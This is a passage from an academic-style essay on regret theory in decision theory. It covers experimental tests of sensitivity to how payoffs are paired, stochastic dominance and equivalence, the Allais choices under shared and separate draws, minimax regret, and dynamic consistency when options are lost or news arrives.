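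The first version fits into two columns, but the second needs three, with the 7 in two of them. Event-splitting therefore favours the safer bet in the same version as regret does, so the two effects are hard to tell apart. When Starmer and Sugden kept the columns the same, the effect of the overlap shrank and was no longer statistically significant, though they still saw a tendency in the direction regret theory predicts.

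More recent experiments on salience theory, in which people give too much weight to states where the payoffs contrast sharply, had the same problem. Herweg and Müller prove that, for choices between two options, salience theory is a special case of a general form of regret theory, so the tests bear on both. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Salience or event-splitting?*, point out that these experiments again changed the number of columns along with the pairing of the payoffs. Once they controlled for this, they found no consistent evidence that the pairing mattered.

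Someone who strongly prefers the riskier bet for other reasons will choose it under both pairings, so their choices won't reveal their concern for regret.

### X against Y in the laboratory

The cleanest test is a choice between X and Y. Their odds are identical, so even a slight concern for the pairing should decide the choice. Each bet also pays each amount in only one column. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2025), in *Uncovering Correlation Sensitivity in Decision Making Under Risk*, used this design with sums of money such as 120, 33 and 0. Loewenfeld's thesis, which contains an earlier version of the work, reports one laboratory and two online experiments with 919 participants and more than 18,000 choices. In some choices, a bonus gave one bet better odds, as with Y+.

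Most people showed no concern for how the two bets' outcomes were paired. About 17 per cent consistently took the bet that would do better in more states, even when the other had better odds. The analysis found no group averse to large regrets. Whether people learned the outcome straight after choosing made no difference, which is surprising if they were trying to avoid an unpleasant feeling.

Two further displays helped to show what the minority was responding to. In one, the bets paid the same in every state, but the table listed their payoffs in different orders, so unequal amounts shared a column. Although there was nothing to regret, 9 per cent chose as if there were. In the other, equal amounts shared a column but belonged to different states, so people had to work out which payoffs went together. Here the figure was 22 per cent. Some of the apparent concern for regret is therefore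 an effect of the layout, but some people seem to want the bet that is more likely to come out ahead and will make an effort to find it.

This makes regret a less likely explanation for the popularity of L2. L1 has a 62 per cent chance of doing better than L2, so the minority that Loewenfeld and Zheng found would take L1. Only aversion to large regrets favours L2, and the pair found no group with that attitude. Event-splitting fits both results better, although the experiments differed in their participants and payoffs.

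### Rearranging the outcomes

What would someone have to deny in order to defend choosing X over Y+? Suppose A has better odds than B. Divide the possibilities into equally likely tickets, enough of them that every payoff takes a whole number. Now rearrange B's payoffs so that its best falls on the same ticket as A's best, its second best on the same ticket as A's second best, and so on. Call the rearranged bet B*. A's better odds mean that its payoff at each rank is at least as high as B's, and higher at some rank. Then:

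1. A is better than B*, by statewise dominance.
2. B* is exactly as good as B, by equivalence.
3. A is better than B, by transitivity.

Statewise dominance, equivalence and transitivity together therefore entail stochastic dominance. (Transitivity has to cover indifference, so that whatever is better than B* is also better than anything equally as good as B*.) For L1 and L2, a hundred tickets are enough. If L2's twenty prizes of €30 are on tickets where L1 pays €30, and its 38 prizes of €9 are on tickets where L1 pays €9, then L1 pays €9 more on four tickets and the same on the other 96.

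Anyone who turns down better odds must reject at least one of the three principles. A follower of regret theory accepts statewise dominance, so they prefer Y+ to Y. But they reject equivalence, because they prefer X to Y by 4 to 2 even though the two bets have the same odds.

Giving up transitivity alone wouldn't help someone who accepts a slightly stronger form of equivalence, which Herweg and colleagues call consistency: if one bet is preferred to another, so is any bet with the same odds as the first. If Y+ is rearranged to pay 0.1, 1.1 and 2.1, it beats X in every state. The rearranged bet is therefore preferred to X, and by consistency so is the original Y+. This argument doesn't use transitivity, which suggests that the real disagreement is about whether the pairing of payoffs should matter.

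Someone who cares only about regret cannot deny equivalence and keep transitivity, since Bikhchandani and Segal showed that transitive preferences of that kind must follow expected utility. In *Correlation Made Simple*, Lanzani (2023) reaches a similar conclusion from a more general starting point, finding that transitivity is the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom to relax if choices are to depend on how payoffs are paired.

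Lanzani's version of transitivity is a strong requirement, however. If a person weakly prefers one set of odds to a second and the second to a third, they must weakly prefer the first to the third under every pairing of the payoffs. Since everyone is indifferent between a bet and itself, applying the axiom to a bet and two copies of it yields equivalence. Someone who accepts transitivity only for particular acts need not accept that step.

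Regret theorists have usually given up transitivity openly. Sugden's *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory* derives a form of the theory for two acts from axioms similar to Savage's, but drops transitivity and strengthens some of the others. In Savage's system, equivalence follows from the axioms, including transitivity, so a person who rejects transitivity needs a separate reason to accept equivalence.

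### Separate draws

The conflict disappears if each bet has its own draw. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan (2023) prove in *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* that regret theory then respects stochastic dominance for any increasing Q. When B is compared with an independent bet that has the same odds, every pairing of a high payoff with a low one is as likely as its mirror image, so the sum is zero. Improving one bet's odds can only move the comparison in that bet's favor.

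Suppose X and Y+ depend on separate draws, so there are nine equally likely pairs of payoffs. The squared differences then add up to 6.86 for Y+ and 5.23 for X, and the person who chose X before now chooses Y+.

Preferences between bets with separate draws can also be transitive, as with the gambler who compared roulette with craps. One suitable curve is Q(x) = aˣ − a⁻ˣ for some a greater than 1. The comparison then reduces to giving each bet a score of its own,

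score(A) = average of a^u(A) ÷ average of a^(−u(A)),

and preferring the higher score. These preferences satisfy stochastic dominance and equivalence as well.

Someone could adopt this as a general policy and treat all bets as if they had separate draws. But if they chose L1 and drew a ticket from state 4, they would take no special notice that L2 would have paid €30 on the same ticket.

### Whether the pairing should count

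The case for equivalence is that a person receives only the payoff of the bet they choose. If a clerk rearranges L2's tickets overnight so that L1 is never worse, a regret-averse person takes L1. If the clerk then puts the tickets back, the same person takes L2. Moving the tickets doesn't change either bet's chance of paying €30, €9 or nothing. If money is all the person wants, it is hard to see why they should care which tickets would have won on a bet they turned down.

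One answer is that people want more than money. Suppose the payoffs of X and Y+ leave out feelings, and that getting less than the other bet would have paid causes distress equal to the square of the difference. With this distress subtracted, X yields −1.21, −0.21 and 2, and Y+ yields 1.1, 2.1 and −3.51. X now has the higher total, and Y+ no longer has better odds, because it can lead to the worst result. This person violates no principle of rational choice and has a good reason to choose X, provided that they will find out what the other bet would have paid.

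A person without such feelings needs another reason, and Wilkinson's partial concern for what is objectively best offers one, especially in moral decisions. Suppose each unit of payoff from X and Y is ten lives saved. Someone who knew the true state would advise choosing Y in two states out of three. Giving that fact some weight doesn't seem foolish, even though both options have the same odds of saving any given number of people.

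Wilkinson argues that any plausible attempt to have such a partial concern has the same costs as regret aversion. For stochastic dominance, a simple version shows how the cost arises. Let a person compare A with B by

expected utility of A − expected utility of B + k · [chance that A is better − chance that B is better],

where k is positive and measures how much they care about choosing what is objectively better. X and Y have the same expected utility, and the last term puts Y ahead by k/3. Raise all of X's payoffs by anything less than k/3, and the person still chooses Y although X has better odds. No positive k is small enough to prevent this. The rule is in fact a form of regret theory, with Q(x) = x + k for gains and x − k for losses.

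The person could use the concern only to break ties in expected utility. They would then always take better odds, because better odds mean a higher expected utility. But they would still deny equivalence and prefer Y to X, X to Z and Z to Y.

A person who follows this rule never gives up more than k of expected utility in a single choice, because the difference between the two chances can't exceed 1. If k is worth a tenth of a life, that may be a reasonable sacrifice for a concern they consider important. Someone who cares *only* about which option is more likely to be better has no such limit on what they give up. In the example with lives, they would choose an option that saves 10, 20 or no people over one that saves 9, 19 or 29. A concern for saving lives can't justify that choice, so Wilkinson's motivation supports at most a modest version of aversion to likely regrets. It gives even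 less support to choosing X over Y+, because Y+ is both more likely to be objectively better and better on average.

In another experiment in Loewenfeld's thesis, run at the Toulouse School of Economics, participants acting as agents chose between two bets on behalf of others, their principals. One bet had better odds, but the other could do better in two states out of three. The principals knew which bet the agent had picked and which state had occurred when they decided whether to pay the agent a bonus. When principals chose for themselves, they nearly always chose the bet with better odds. But they tended to reward agents whose bet had happened to beat the alternative, so many were more likely to pay a bonus for the bet they would have rejected. Most agents expected this and still chose the bet with better odds.

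The principals' own choices suggest that they didn't think beating the alternative was worth accepting worse odds. They stopped considering the odds only once they knew the result. An agent who wants the bonus has a sound reason to take the bet that is more likely to earn it, but that reason comes from how someone else judges the choice.

Manski's position lets a regret-averse person compromise. He doesn't call it irrational to ignore probabilities, but he thinks a person who uses them should discard every act with worse odds and may then apply another rule to the acts that remain. If the choice is between X and Y+, that person should discard X and take Y+, however averse they are to large regrets.

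Discarding dominated acts first satisfies the principle, but it makes the choice depend on tiny differences. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan note that a slight change in one outcome can stop stochastic dominance from applying. If the smallest payoff of Y+ falls from 0.1 to −0.001, Y+ no longer has better odds than X at every level, because X never pays less than zero. The person can then no longer discard X, and squaring the differences puts X ahead by about 4.00 to 2.42. But if it is unreasonable to choose X over payoffs of 1.1, 2.1 and 0, lowering the last payoff by a thousandth can hardly make it reasonable. Someone who thinks Y+ is clearly better than X therefore has reason to doubt the use of squared differences, and discarding dominated acts first doesn't remove that doubt.

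## The Allais choices, with shared and with separate draws

Choices that follow regret theory can violate transitivity, equivalence and stochastic dominance, but they satisfy the sure-thing principle. People often assume otherwise because regret is a familiar explanation for the Allais choices, the best-known challenge to that principle. Maurice Allais used these choices in the early 1950s to attack expected utility theory. Mongin (2019), who studied the 1952 Paris conference where the debate took place, stresses that Allais was arguing about "the rational man", not about how real people behave.

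Regret theory can violate the independence axiom, which differs from the sure-thing principle when two lotteries have separate draws. The two principles are easy to confuse. Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan, for example, treat them as two names for one axiom.

### One urn for both choices

An urn holds 100 numbered balls. Someone draws one ball, and its number determines what each act pays.

| Act | Balls 1–10 | Balls 11–99 | Ball 100 |
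|---|---|---|---|
| Choice 1, risky | 5 million | 1 million | 0 |
| Choice 1, safe | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| Choice 2, risky | 5 million | 0 | 0 |
| Choice 2, safer | 1 million | 0 | 1 million |

Many people take the safe act in Choice 1 and the risky act in Choice 2. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) report in *Counterfactual Desirability* that experiments have repeatedly confirmed this pattern. But the choices differ only on balls 11–99, where both acts pay 1 million in Choice 1 and nothing in Choice 2. Under the sure-thing principle, a change that affects both acts equally cannot alter the preference between them.

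It cannot alter a regret theorist's preference either. In both choices, the comparison of the risky act with the other one is

0.10 · Q(u(5 million) − u(1 million)) + 0.89 · Q(0) + 0.01 · Q(u(0) − u(1 million)).

Since Q(0) is zero, the middle term is zero whether both acts pay 1 million or nothing on balls 11–99. Suppose the utilities of nothing, 1 million and 5 million are 0, 1 and 1.2, and the person squares the differences in utility but keeps their signs. Balls 1–10 then contribute 0.004 in favour of the risky act and ball 100 contributes 0.010 against it, so the person turns down the risky act in both choices. Someone who maximises expected utility with the same utilities takes it in both, by 1.01 to 1 in Choice 1 and by 0.12 to 0.11 in Choice 2.

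Regret seems to explain the usual pattern because the common explanation, which Bradley and Stefánsson describe, leaves out how often people lose. It relies on the true observation that getting nothing after turning down a certain prize would cause considerable regret, whereas someone who takes the risky act in Choice 2 and gets nothing would probably have got nothing anyway. In Choice 2 the risky act pays nothing on 90 balls, and the safer act would have paid on only one of them. In Choice 1 the risky act pays nothing on a single ball, and the safe act would have paid on it. The chance of missing 1 million is therefore 1 per cent in both choices.

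The common explanation works better for a different kind of regret. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Meaning of "Darn it!"*, distinguish twelve kinds, including one that compares a person's result with what they could have *expected* from the other act. On ball 100, someone who took the risky act would compare 0 with 1 in Choice 1, but only with 0.11 in Choice 2. Suppose a person squares the gap between each possible result and the other act's expected utility, keeps the sign, and averages. The safe act then scores higher in Choice 1 (−0.0001 against −0.006), and the risky act scores higher in Choice 2 (0.108 against 0.072). This person violates the sure-thing principle because the payoff on balls 11–99 changes the benchmark for every other ball, whereas in regret theory the benchmark on each ball is what the other act pays on that ball.

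A regret theorist can even accept the usual argument for the sure-thing principle. Paul Samuelson argued that a coin cannot land both heads and tails, so the prizes on tails should not affect which prize a person prefers on heads. In regret theory they never do. A regret theorist instead rejects the assumption that only what actually happens matters, which Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism. They point out that ethical actualism does not by itself imply the sure-thing principle, although defenders of the principle have often relied on it. Regret theory shows that a person can also keep the principle without assuming ethical actualism.

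### A separate draw for each lottery

Choice 2 is usually a choice between two lotteries, a 10 per cent chance of 5 million and an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. That description doesn't say whether one draw decides both. Suppose each lottery has its own urn. There are now four possible combinations:

| 5 million lottery | 1 million lottery | Probability | Difference in utility | Squared difference × probability |
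|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays | Pays nothing | 0.089 | 1.2 | 0.1282 for the 5 million lottery |
| Pays | Pays | 0.011 | 0.2 | 0.0004 for the 5 million lottery |
| Pays nothing | Pays | 0.099 | 1 | 0.0990 for the 1 million lottery |
| Pays nothing | Pays nothing | 0.801 | 0 | 0 |

With separate draws, the person who turned down the risky act with one urn takes the 5 million lottery in Choice 2, by 0.1286 to 0.0990. Separate draws make no difference in Choice 1, because the safe lottery pays 1 million whichever ball is drawn. The person therefore takes the safe lottery in Choice 1 and the 5 million lottery in Choice 2, which is the Allais pattern.

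The common explanation gives the wrong reason here too. Using two urns instead of one raises the chance of taking the 5 million lottery and missing 1 million from 1 per cent to 9.9 per cent, which counts against that lottery. But taking the 1 million lottery can now lead to a larger regret. With one urn, it paid on every ball that paid 5 million, whereas with two there is an 8.9 per cent chance that it pays nothing while the other lottery pays 5 million.

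This pattern breaks the independence axiom. In Choice 1, both lotteries include an 89 per cent chance of 1 million. In the remaining 11 per cent of cases, the safe lottery pays 1 million and the risky one pays 5 million ten times out of eleven. Choice 2 replaces the shared 89 per cent chance of 1 million with an 89 per cent chance of nothing. The axiom requires the same choice both times, however the organiser arranges the draws. With separate draws, though, one lottery can land on its shared part while the other doesn't, so the shared part can affect a regret theorist's choice. Regret theorists also reject equivalence, since the odds in Choice 2 are the same with one urn or two.

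Whether the lotteries share a draw affects Savage's famous answer to Allais. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020) discuss how Savage first made the Allais choices himself and then judged them an error. He had rewritten the lotteries as prizes on a hundred numbered tickets, which put the prizes they had in common in one column. This rewriting makes no difference to an expected utility maximiser, but it changes the problem for a regret theorist because it turns two draws into one.

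### Who shows the pattern

Let a be the gain in utility from nothing to 1 million, and b the gain from 1 million to 5 million. Moving from one urn to two shifts the comparison in Choice 2 towards the 5 million lottery by

0.089 · [Q(a + b) − Q(a) − Q(b)].

The bracket contains the same quantities that determined whether preferences among three bets form a cycle. It is positive for someone averse to large regrets and zero for an expected utility maximiser. It can be negative for someone averse to likely regrets, so the opposite pattern is possible. For example, if Q is the square root and 5 million has a utility of 1.02, the person takes the risky lottery in Choice 1, by 0.014 to 0.010, and the 1 million lottery in Choice 2, by 0.099 to 0.091.

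Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan show that the Allais pattern requires a positive bracket and a preference for the safe lottery in Choice 1. They also call these conditions sufficient, but the bracket must be large enough to reverse the preference in Choice 2. If 5 million has a utility of 1.03 and the person squares the differences, both conditions hold, yet the person still chooses the 1 million lottery in Choice 2, where it scores 0.0990 against 0.0944. With squared differences, the pattern appears only if the utility of 5 million is between about 1.05 and 1.32.

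Whether the Allais pattern appears can also depend on wealth. In one of Bardakhchyan and Allahverdyan's examples, utility rises with the logarithm of wealth and Q is a curve that keeps preferences between separate lotteries transitive. A person who starts with more than about $21,000 takes the risky lottery both times, while a poorer person shows the Allais pattern. If every prize were a thousand times smaller, the threshold would be about $21. Their model therefore fits reports that the pattern can disappear when prizes are small.

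They also note that people follow expected utility theory more often when a table displays the shared prizes in a column. Because they treat the two lotteries as separate in both displays, they conclude that these people were not using regret theory. But someone who sees a shared column may well assume a single draw, and regret theory then requires the same choice both times. So the display effect can't rule out regret unless people know how the draws work.

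Separate draws also leave the person with no result to compare with their own if the organiser never runs the lottery they turned down. Bovens and Rabinowicz make this point about a choice between drawing from an urn and tossing a coin. A person who draws from the urn can't say what the coin would have shown, because nobody tossed it. The calculation with 0.089 makes most sense when both draws take place. Otherwise the person has to average over results that never occurred.

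### What minimax regret keeps

Minimax regret also produces the Allais pattern when the draws are separate. In Choice 1 the largest regret is 1 for the risky act and 0.2 for the safe one, and with one urn these values are the same in Choice 2. With separate draws, the 1 million lottery can pay nothing when the other pays 5 million, so its largest regret rises to 1.2 while the other's stays at 1. This combination has a probability of only 0.089, but the person ignores that and switches to the 5 million lottery. Minimax regret respects the independence axiom when a person averages over a mixing device within each state. Here each combination of draws is a separate state, so there is nothing to average within a state.

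With only two acts on the menu, minimax regret satisfies the sure-thing principle, because neither act has any regret in a state where they pay the same. A third act can weaken this. Suppose F, G and H have these utilities:

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 8 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| G | 2 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 |

F ranks above G. If we lower the payoff of F and G in state 3 to 0 and leave H unchanged, F and G each have a regret of 20 in that state. This exceeds their regrets in every other state, so they tie. Changing a payoff they share therefore turns the preference for F into indifference.

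Changing the shared outcome can never reverse the preference, however. If r is the regret that F and G share in state 3, F's largest regret is the larger of r and 4, and G's is the larger of r and 6, so F's is never above G's. Minimax regret therefore satisfies a weak sure-thing principle, which says that when two acts share an outcome in some state, changing that outcome can create a tie but cannot put the worse act ahead.

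A person could break the tie by comparing the next-largest regrets, which are 4 for F and 6 for G. That restores the full principle but makes the choice depend on how finely someone describes the states, which violates a principle on Milnor's list. For example, two acts with regrets of (5, 0) and (0, 5) tie, but if the person splits state 1 into two identical states, the regrets become (5, 5, 0) and (0, 0, 5), and the person would choose the second act.

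### Writing regret into the outcomes

These conflicts arise while outcomes are amounts of money. If they also include regret, as Bell proposed in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, receiving 1 million after missing 5 million differs from receiving 1 million and missing nothing. Suppose that missing a better prize causes distress equal to three times the square of the shortfall. The outcomes then have these utilities:

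| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 1.2 |
| 1 million, nothing better missed | 1 |
| 1 million, having missed 5 million | 0.88 |
| Nothing, with no prize missed | 0 |
| Nothing, having missed 1 million | −3 |
| Nothing, having missed 5 million | −4.32 |

In Choice 1, the safe lottery has an expected utility of 0.988 and the risky one 0.980. In Choice 2 with separate draws, the 5 million lottery has an expected utility of −0.177 and the 1 million lottery −0.276. The person therefore makes the Allais choices by maximising expected utility.

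They don't violate the independence axiom either. Choice 2 can leave them with nothing after missing 5 million, which cannot happen in Choice 1, so Choice 2 is no longer Choice 1 with a shared component replaced. The other principles hold again for the same reason. Two bets with the same odds of each sum of money can have different odds of these fuller outcomes, so preferring one of them doesn't violate equivalence. The circular preference among bets X, Y and Z also disappears, as Loomes and Sugden argued for people who feel regret. Bell presents this as an improvement to expected utility theory both as a guide to what people should do and as a way to predict what they will do.

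But the principles now constrain actual choices much less. Nobody can offer a person a straight choice between "1 million, having missed 5 million" and "1 million, having missed nothing", because what the person misses depends on what else is on offer. Since no choice can reveal preferences like this one, the requirement that they be consistent is easy to meet.

### Which differences may count

The philosopher John Broome built an argument about rationality around this problem. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, presents it with Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice denies that his preferences are circular. He says that staying at home would look cowardly if the alternative was mountaineering but not if it was Rome,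 so it is a different outcome in each case. His explanation is plausible, but if he may always split an outcome in this way, transitivity doesn't rule out any pattern of preferences.

Broome's first remedy is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His second is to let people distinguish outcomes as finely as they like, but require them to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Both remedies require judging whether some preferences are reasonable, not just whether they are consistent with each other. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), Broome used this point against philosophers who, following David Hume, hold that no single preference can be irrational but some combinations can. He argued that unless these philosophers judge single preferences, they cannot rule out any pattern of choices.

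James Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean by asking whether Maurice would prefer staying at home, in the situation where Rome was the alternative, to mountaineering. If he would, he really does care about the relation between home and the mountains, and his preferences are rational. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same circular preferences, but because she feels homesick in Rome if she could have stayed at home. She doesn't prefer staying at home to mountaineering under any description, so she fails Dreier's test, although her reason seems no worse than Maurice's. Mamou thinks standard decision theory cannot say which descriptions are legitimate, because it assumes that the description already includes everything relevant to the person.

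A regret-averse person would easily pass a test like Dreier's, since they do care how their prize compares with the one they missed. Broome's remedies are stricter, because they require the missed 5 million to give the person a *reason* to value their 1 million less. If it does, the outcomes are different and the Allais choices violate no principle, but if it doesn't, the person has no justification for those choices. The independence axiom survives either way, but only because whether regret should matter must now be settled when describing the outcomes.

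Reasons other than felt distress could also meet Broome's standard. Bradley and Stefánsson imagine a hospital with one kidney and two patients who have equal claims to it. One of them dies. Most people think this is less bad if the hospital held a fair lottery, because the patient who died at least had a chance. What could have happened matters here even if nobody feels better for it. But it matters because of fairness to the patient, and a person who chooses between two lotteries for themselves treats nobody unfairly by missing 5 million.

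### Felt regret as a fact or as self-inflicted harm

In their 1982 paper, Loomes and Sugden argued that people who feel regret are not irrational to take it into account, because a feeling that will follow a choice is one of its consequences, like a headache. Sugden later added that the theory represents people as maximising the utility they expect to experience, which decision theorists ought to recognise as rational. But the decision theorists Han Bleichrodt and Peter Wakker regard this regret as a harm that people inflict on themselves. In their view, the missed 5 million takes nothing away from the person who has 1 million, and that person would be better off if they stopped thinking about it.

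The winning numbers in the Dutch postcode lottery are postcodes, so people who didn't buy a ticket can find out that they would have won. The psychologist Marcel Zeelenberg presented results in which anticipated regret predicted whether people expected to play, more strongly than it did for the ordinary state lottery. Loomes and Sugden can argue that buying a ticket is sensible if missing out while the whole street wins would be miserable, but Bleichrodt and Wakker can object that the misery is avoidable and that the lottery profits from it.

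Bovens and Rabinowicz give some support to the view that people can change how much regret they feel. In their example, a player wins $1 by drawing a white ball from an urn, and every number of white balls from none to a million is equally likely. A player who loses can compare the result with the $1 they might have won, with the 50 cents they expected before the draw, or with the 33 cents they would expect now, since drawing a black ball suggests that the urn has fewer white balls. The shortfall depends on the comparison, and Bovens and Rabinowicz suggest steering people who can't stop feeling regret towards the comparison that hurts least. They also argue that, on Broome's account of how good an act is, anticipated regret can explain behaviour but carries no normative weight.

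The two sides disagree less than it seems, because their advice applies at different times. Someone who is terrified of flying can sensibly take the train tomorrow and also look for a way to overcome the fear. Similarly, Loomes and Sugden are right that a person who will be miserable about missing out on 5 million has a reason to avoid that misery when choosing today. Bleichrodt and Wakker may also be right that this person should want to become someone who wouldn't mind, and there is perhaps a better reason to do that.

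Neither argument helps someone who feels no regret but still wants to avoid large shortfalls. Both assume that the person feels regret, which they take into account in Loomes and Sugden's argument and get rid of in Bleichrodt and Wakker's. This person will be equally content with 1 million whatever the other lottery paid, so they need some other reason to care about the shortfall.

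## Choices made in stages

A person who follows minimax regret chooses B when the options are A = (8, 0), B = (2, 4) and C = (0, 10), but chooses A when C isn't available. Suppose they choose in two steps. In the morning they either take C or turn it down. If they turn it down, they choose between A and B in the afternoon. They learn nothing about the state between the two steps.

In the morning the person plans to take B and turns C down. In the afternoon only A and B remain. If the person now compares only these two, they take A. They end up with the option they ranked last in the morning, although neither their information nor their tastes have changed. *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty* (Hayashi, 2008) gives an example with the same structure.

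The plan would also have failed if A had become unavailable first. With only B and C left, the largest regrets are 6 for B and 2 for C, so the person takes C. The person therefore chooses B from all three options but rejects it when it is paired with either of the others. This means the final choice can depend on the order in which a person eliminates options, a worry Hayashi finds already in Chernoff's case against menu dependence.

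Foresight helps only a little. Someone who knows in the morning that turning C down will lead to A is really choosing between A and C. The largest regret is then 10 for A and 8 for C, so they take C, which avoids A but still doesn't get them B.

They would therefore pay to commit themselves to B. With a fee of f, B yields (2 − f, 4 − f) and its largest regret is 6 + f, which is less than C's 8 if f is below 2. At a fee of 1.9, they end up with (0.1, 2.1). They could have had (2, 4) for free by turning C down and then taking B, and the only obstacle was that they would prefer A in the afternoon. If the seller later offers to release them, they will pay up to 1 to exchange B for A, because C is no longer available. Someone who didn't foresee that offer could pay 2.8 in total for A, which was free from the start.

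### Counting options that are gone

The person can avoid these fees by still measuring A and B against the best of all three options in the afternoon, including C, as they did in the morning. They then take B as planned. Halpern and Leung (2016), in *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, call options like C forgone opportunities. They distinguish between the menu a person chooses from and the menu used to measure regret, which can be larger.

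Their main example is a student with an exam in two days, which may be hard or easy. These utilities fit the conditions they set:

| Plan | Hard exam | Easy exam | Largest regret, all three plans | Largest regret on day 2, remaining plans only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 10 | 0 | 7 | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | **6** | 3 |
| Play both days | 2 | 7 | 8 | **2** |

On the first day, the student plays and intends to study the next day. By the second day, studying on both days is no longer possible. The student plays again unless they still take that lost option into account, in which case they study.

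This works whenever no new information arrives. If the benchmark stays the same, each plan's largest regret does too, so the plan whose largest regret is smallest remains the best of those still available.

Forgetting a lost option can also make an investor hold on to a falling stock. In another of Hayashi's examples, an investor can sell now for a net gain of 0 or wait. The price first rises by 5 or falls by 7. After a rise it gains another 14 or loses 4, and after a fall it gains 11 or loses 9. Minimax regret supports holding the stock at first and selling if the price falls. After a fall, selling yields a net −7, while holding yields 4 or −16. If the investor no longer counts the chance to sell at the start, the largest possible regret is 11 for selling and 9 for holding, so they hold. If they still count it, the figure for holding rises to 16 while the figure for selling stays at 11,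 so they sell.

But counting lost options also has a drawback. It can lead two people with the same options, beliefs and tastes to choose differently because of offers that neither can now accept. Halpern and Leung describe two people who each have to choose between (1, 2) and (2.1, 1). One has turned down (3, 0) and planned to take (2.1, 1). The other has turned down (0, 3) and planned to take (1, 2). Both plans can be carried out only if lost options count, since anyone who ignores them must choose the same way in both positions.

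For someone who wants to limit their biggest mistake, continuing to count C is probably still the better policy. If state 2 occurs, the person who turned down C passed up 10. Ignoring C in the afternoon would make that mistake look smaller only by leaving out the option that reveals it. It is harder to decide how far back to count lost options. Suppose a manager turns down C and leaves, and a successor must choose between A and B for the same firm. A successor who counts only their own options takes A, while the first manager would have taken B. Halpern and Leung suggest that recently lost options might deserve more weight than old ones. That would stop people from measuring today's job against every career they ever turned down, but the benchmark would change over time, so plans could fail again.

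### When news arrives

Counting every lost option doesn't guarantee consistency if the person receives information and is unsure of the probabilities. For example, a doctor has two treatments, F and G. Sixty per cent of patients have condition 1 and the rest have condition 2. F yields 3 for condition 1 and 0 for condition 2, while G yields 0 and 4. Half of all patients test positive, but nobody knows how the test relates to the conditions. The share with condition 1 could be anything from 20 to 100 per cent among those who test positive, and likewise among those who test negative, but the two shares must average 60 per cent.

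The doctor chooses the treatment whose highest expected regret is smallest:

| | Treatment F | Treatment G |
|---|---|---|
| Before the test | 0.4 × 4 = **1.6** | 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 |
| After a positive result | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 1 × 3 = **3** |
| After a negative result | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 | 1 × 3 = **3** |

Before the test, the doctor plans to use F whatever the result. (Using one treatment for positive results and the other for negative ones has a maximum expected regret of 3.1.) After the test, the doctor uses G whatever the result. All the options are still available, so the switch is due only to learning the result. A doctor who foresees the switch would give up almost 0.2 units of utility to treat the patient before the result arrives, even though the test is free and the doctor could ignore it.

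The economists Epstein and Schneider identified a condition, called rectangularity, that prevents such reversals for a related rule. Hayashi shows that it also prevents them for expected regret as long as the menu doesn't change. Rectangularity requires that the set of probability distributions allow free combination. For example, if one distribution in the set gives condition 1 a 20 per cent chance after a positive result, and another gives it a 20 per cent chance after a negative result, the set must also contain a distribution that gives it a 20 per cent chance after either result.

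The doctor's set fails this test because the two shares have to average 60 per cent. Adding the missing combinations would make the doctor's plan consistent, because the doctor would then choose G from the start, by 3 to 3.2. But this has a serious drawback, because the doctor would have to ignore solid evidence that the overall share of condition 1 is 60 per cent and treat it as anything from 20 to 100 per cent.

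Halpern and Leung generalise the condition to a rule that multiplies each distribution's expected regret by a weight. News lowers the weight of any distribution under which that news was unlikely. This is a sensible way to learn about a biased coin, since a hundred tosses should count against some biases. It doesn't help the doctor, because every distribution in the set gives a positive result the same probability. For a fixed menu, Halpern and Leung prove that their principles of consistent choice hold if a person can work out the highest weighted regret in two steps, first after each possible piece of news and then across all the possible pieces of news.

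A single distribution always passes that test. So someone who has one and minimises the average of their regrets raised to a fixed power can be averse to large regrets and still keep to every plan, provided that they update by Bayes' rule and keep measuring regret against options that are no longer available. This is because the average they minimise at the start is the sum of the averages after each possible piece of news, weighted by the probability of that news.

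If lost options don't count towards regret, regret can have very little effect on choices that stay consistent over time. Hayashi asks when a person's earlier and later preferences will never conflict, whether because of news or a shrinking menu. In his general model of regret, this requires the person to maximise expected utility at every stage after the first. Regret can still affect the first stage, but only if news arrives immediately after it. Adding an earlier stage without news removes that exception.

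### Preferring not to know

The doctor avoids information without having any feelings about it. A more familiar reason to avoid information is that learning how a rejected option turned out can hurt. Suppose a person chooses a certain 5 units of utility over an option that yields 0 or 10 with equal probability. If they never learn the result, they compare their 5 with an expected 5 and feel nothing. If they do learn it, they find that they are either 5 ahead or 5 behind. If being behind hurts twice as much as being ahead by the same amount pleases, the average effect of learning is (5 − 10)/2, or −2.5.

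The asymmetry matters because in regret theory Q(−x) = −Q(x), so the two results would cancel. In *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, Krähmer and Stone (2005) instead use a function that is concave throughout, and prove that a person with such feelings always prefers to learn less about rejected options after choosing. In most of the experiments they review, the feedback people expected affected their choices. In several, people became more willing to take a risk if they would learn the risky option's outcome whatever they chose. Feedback had no such effect in Loewenfeld and Zheng's bets, so the feeling may depend on the setting.

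If nothing remains to be decided, not learning how a rejected option turned out is a sensible way to avoid the pain of regret. Someone who nearly bought a house loses nothing by not looking up its price. A person who feels no regret has no such reason to avoid the information, because they missed out on the same amount whether they know it or not.

Avoiding information to escape regret is harder to judge when the information could improve a later choice. In one version of Krähmer and Stone's model, a person chooses twice between the same two options, and each option's second payoff is a fixed multiple of its first. After the first choice, they receive bad news about the option they took that doesn't reveal exact payoffs. Someone who feels no regret always switches after such news. Someone who cares enough about regret may stay, because switching would reveal what the other option would have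 paid the first time. The model could explain why people stay loyal to a brand after others have stopped recommending it.

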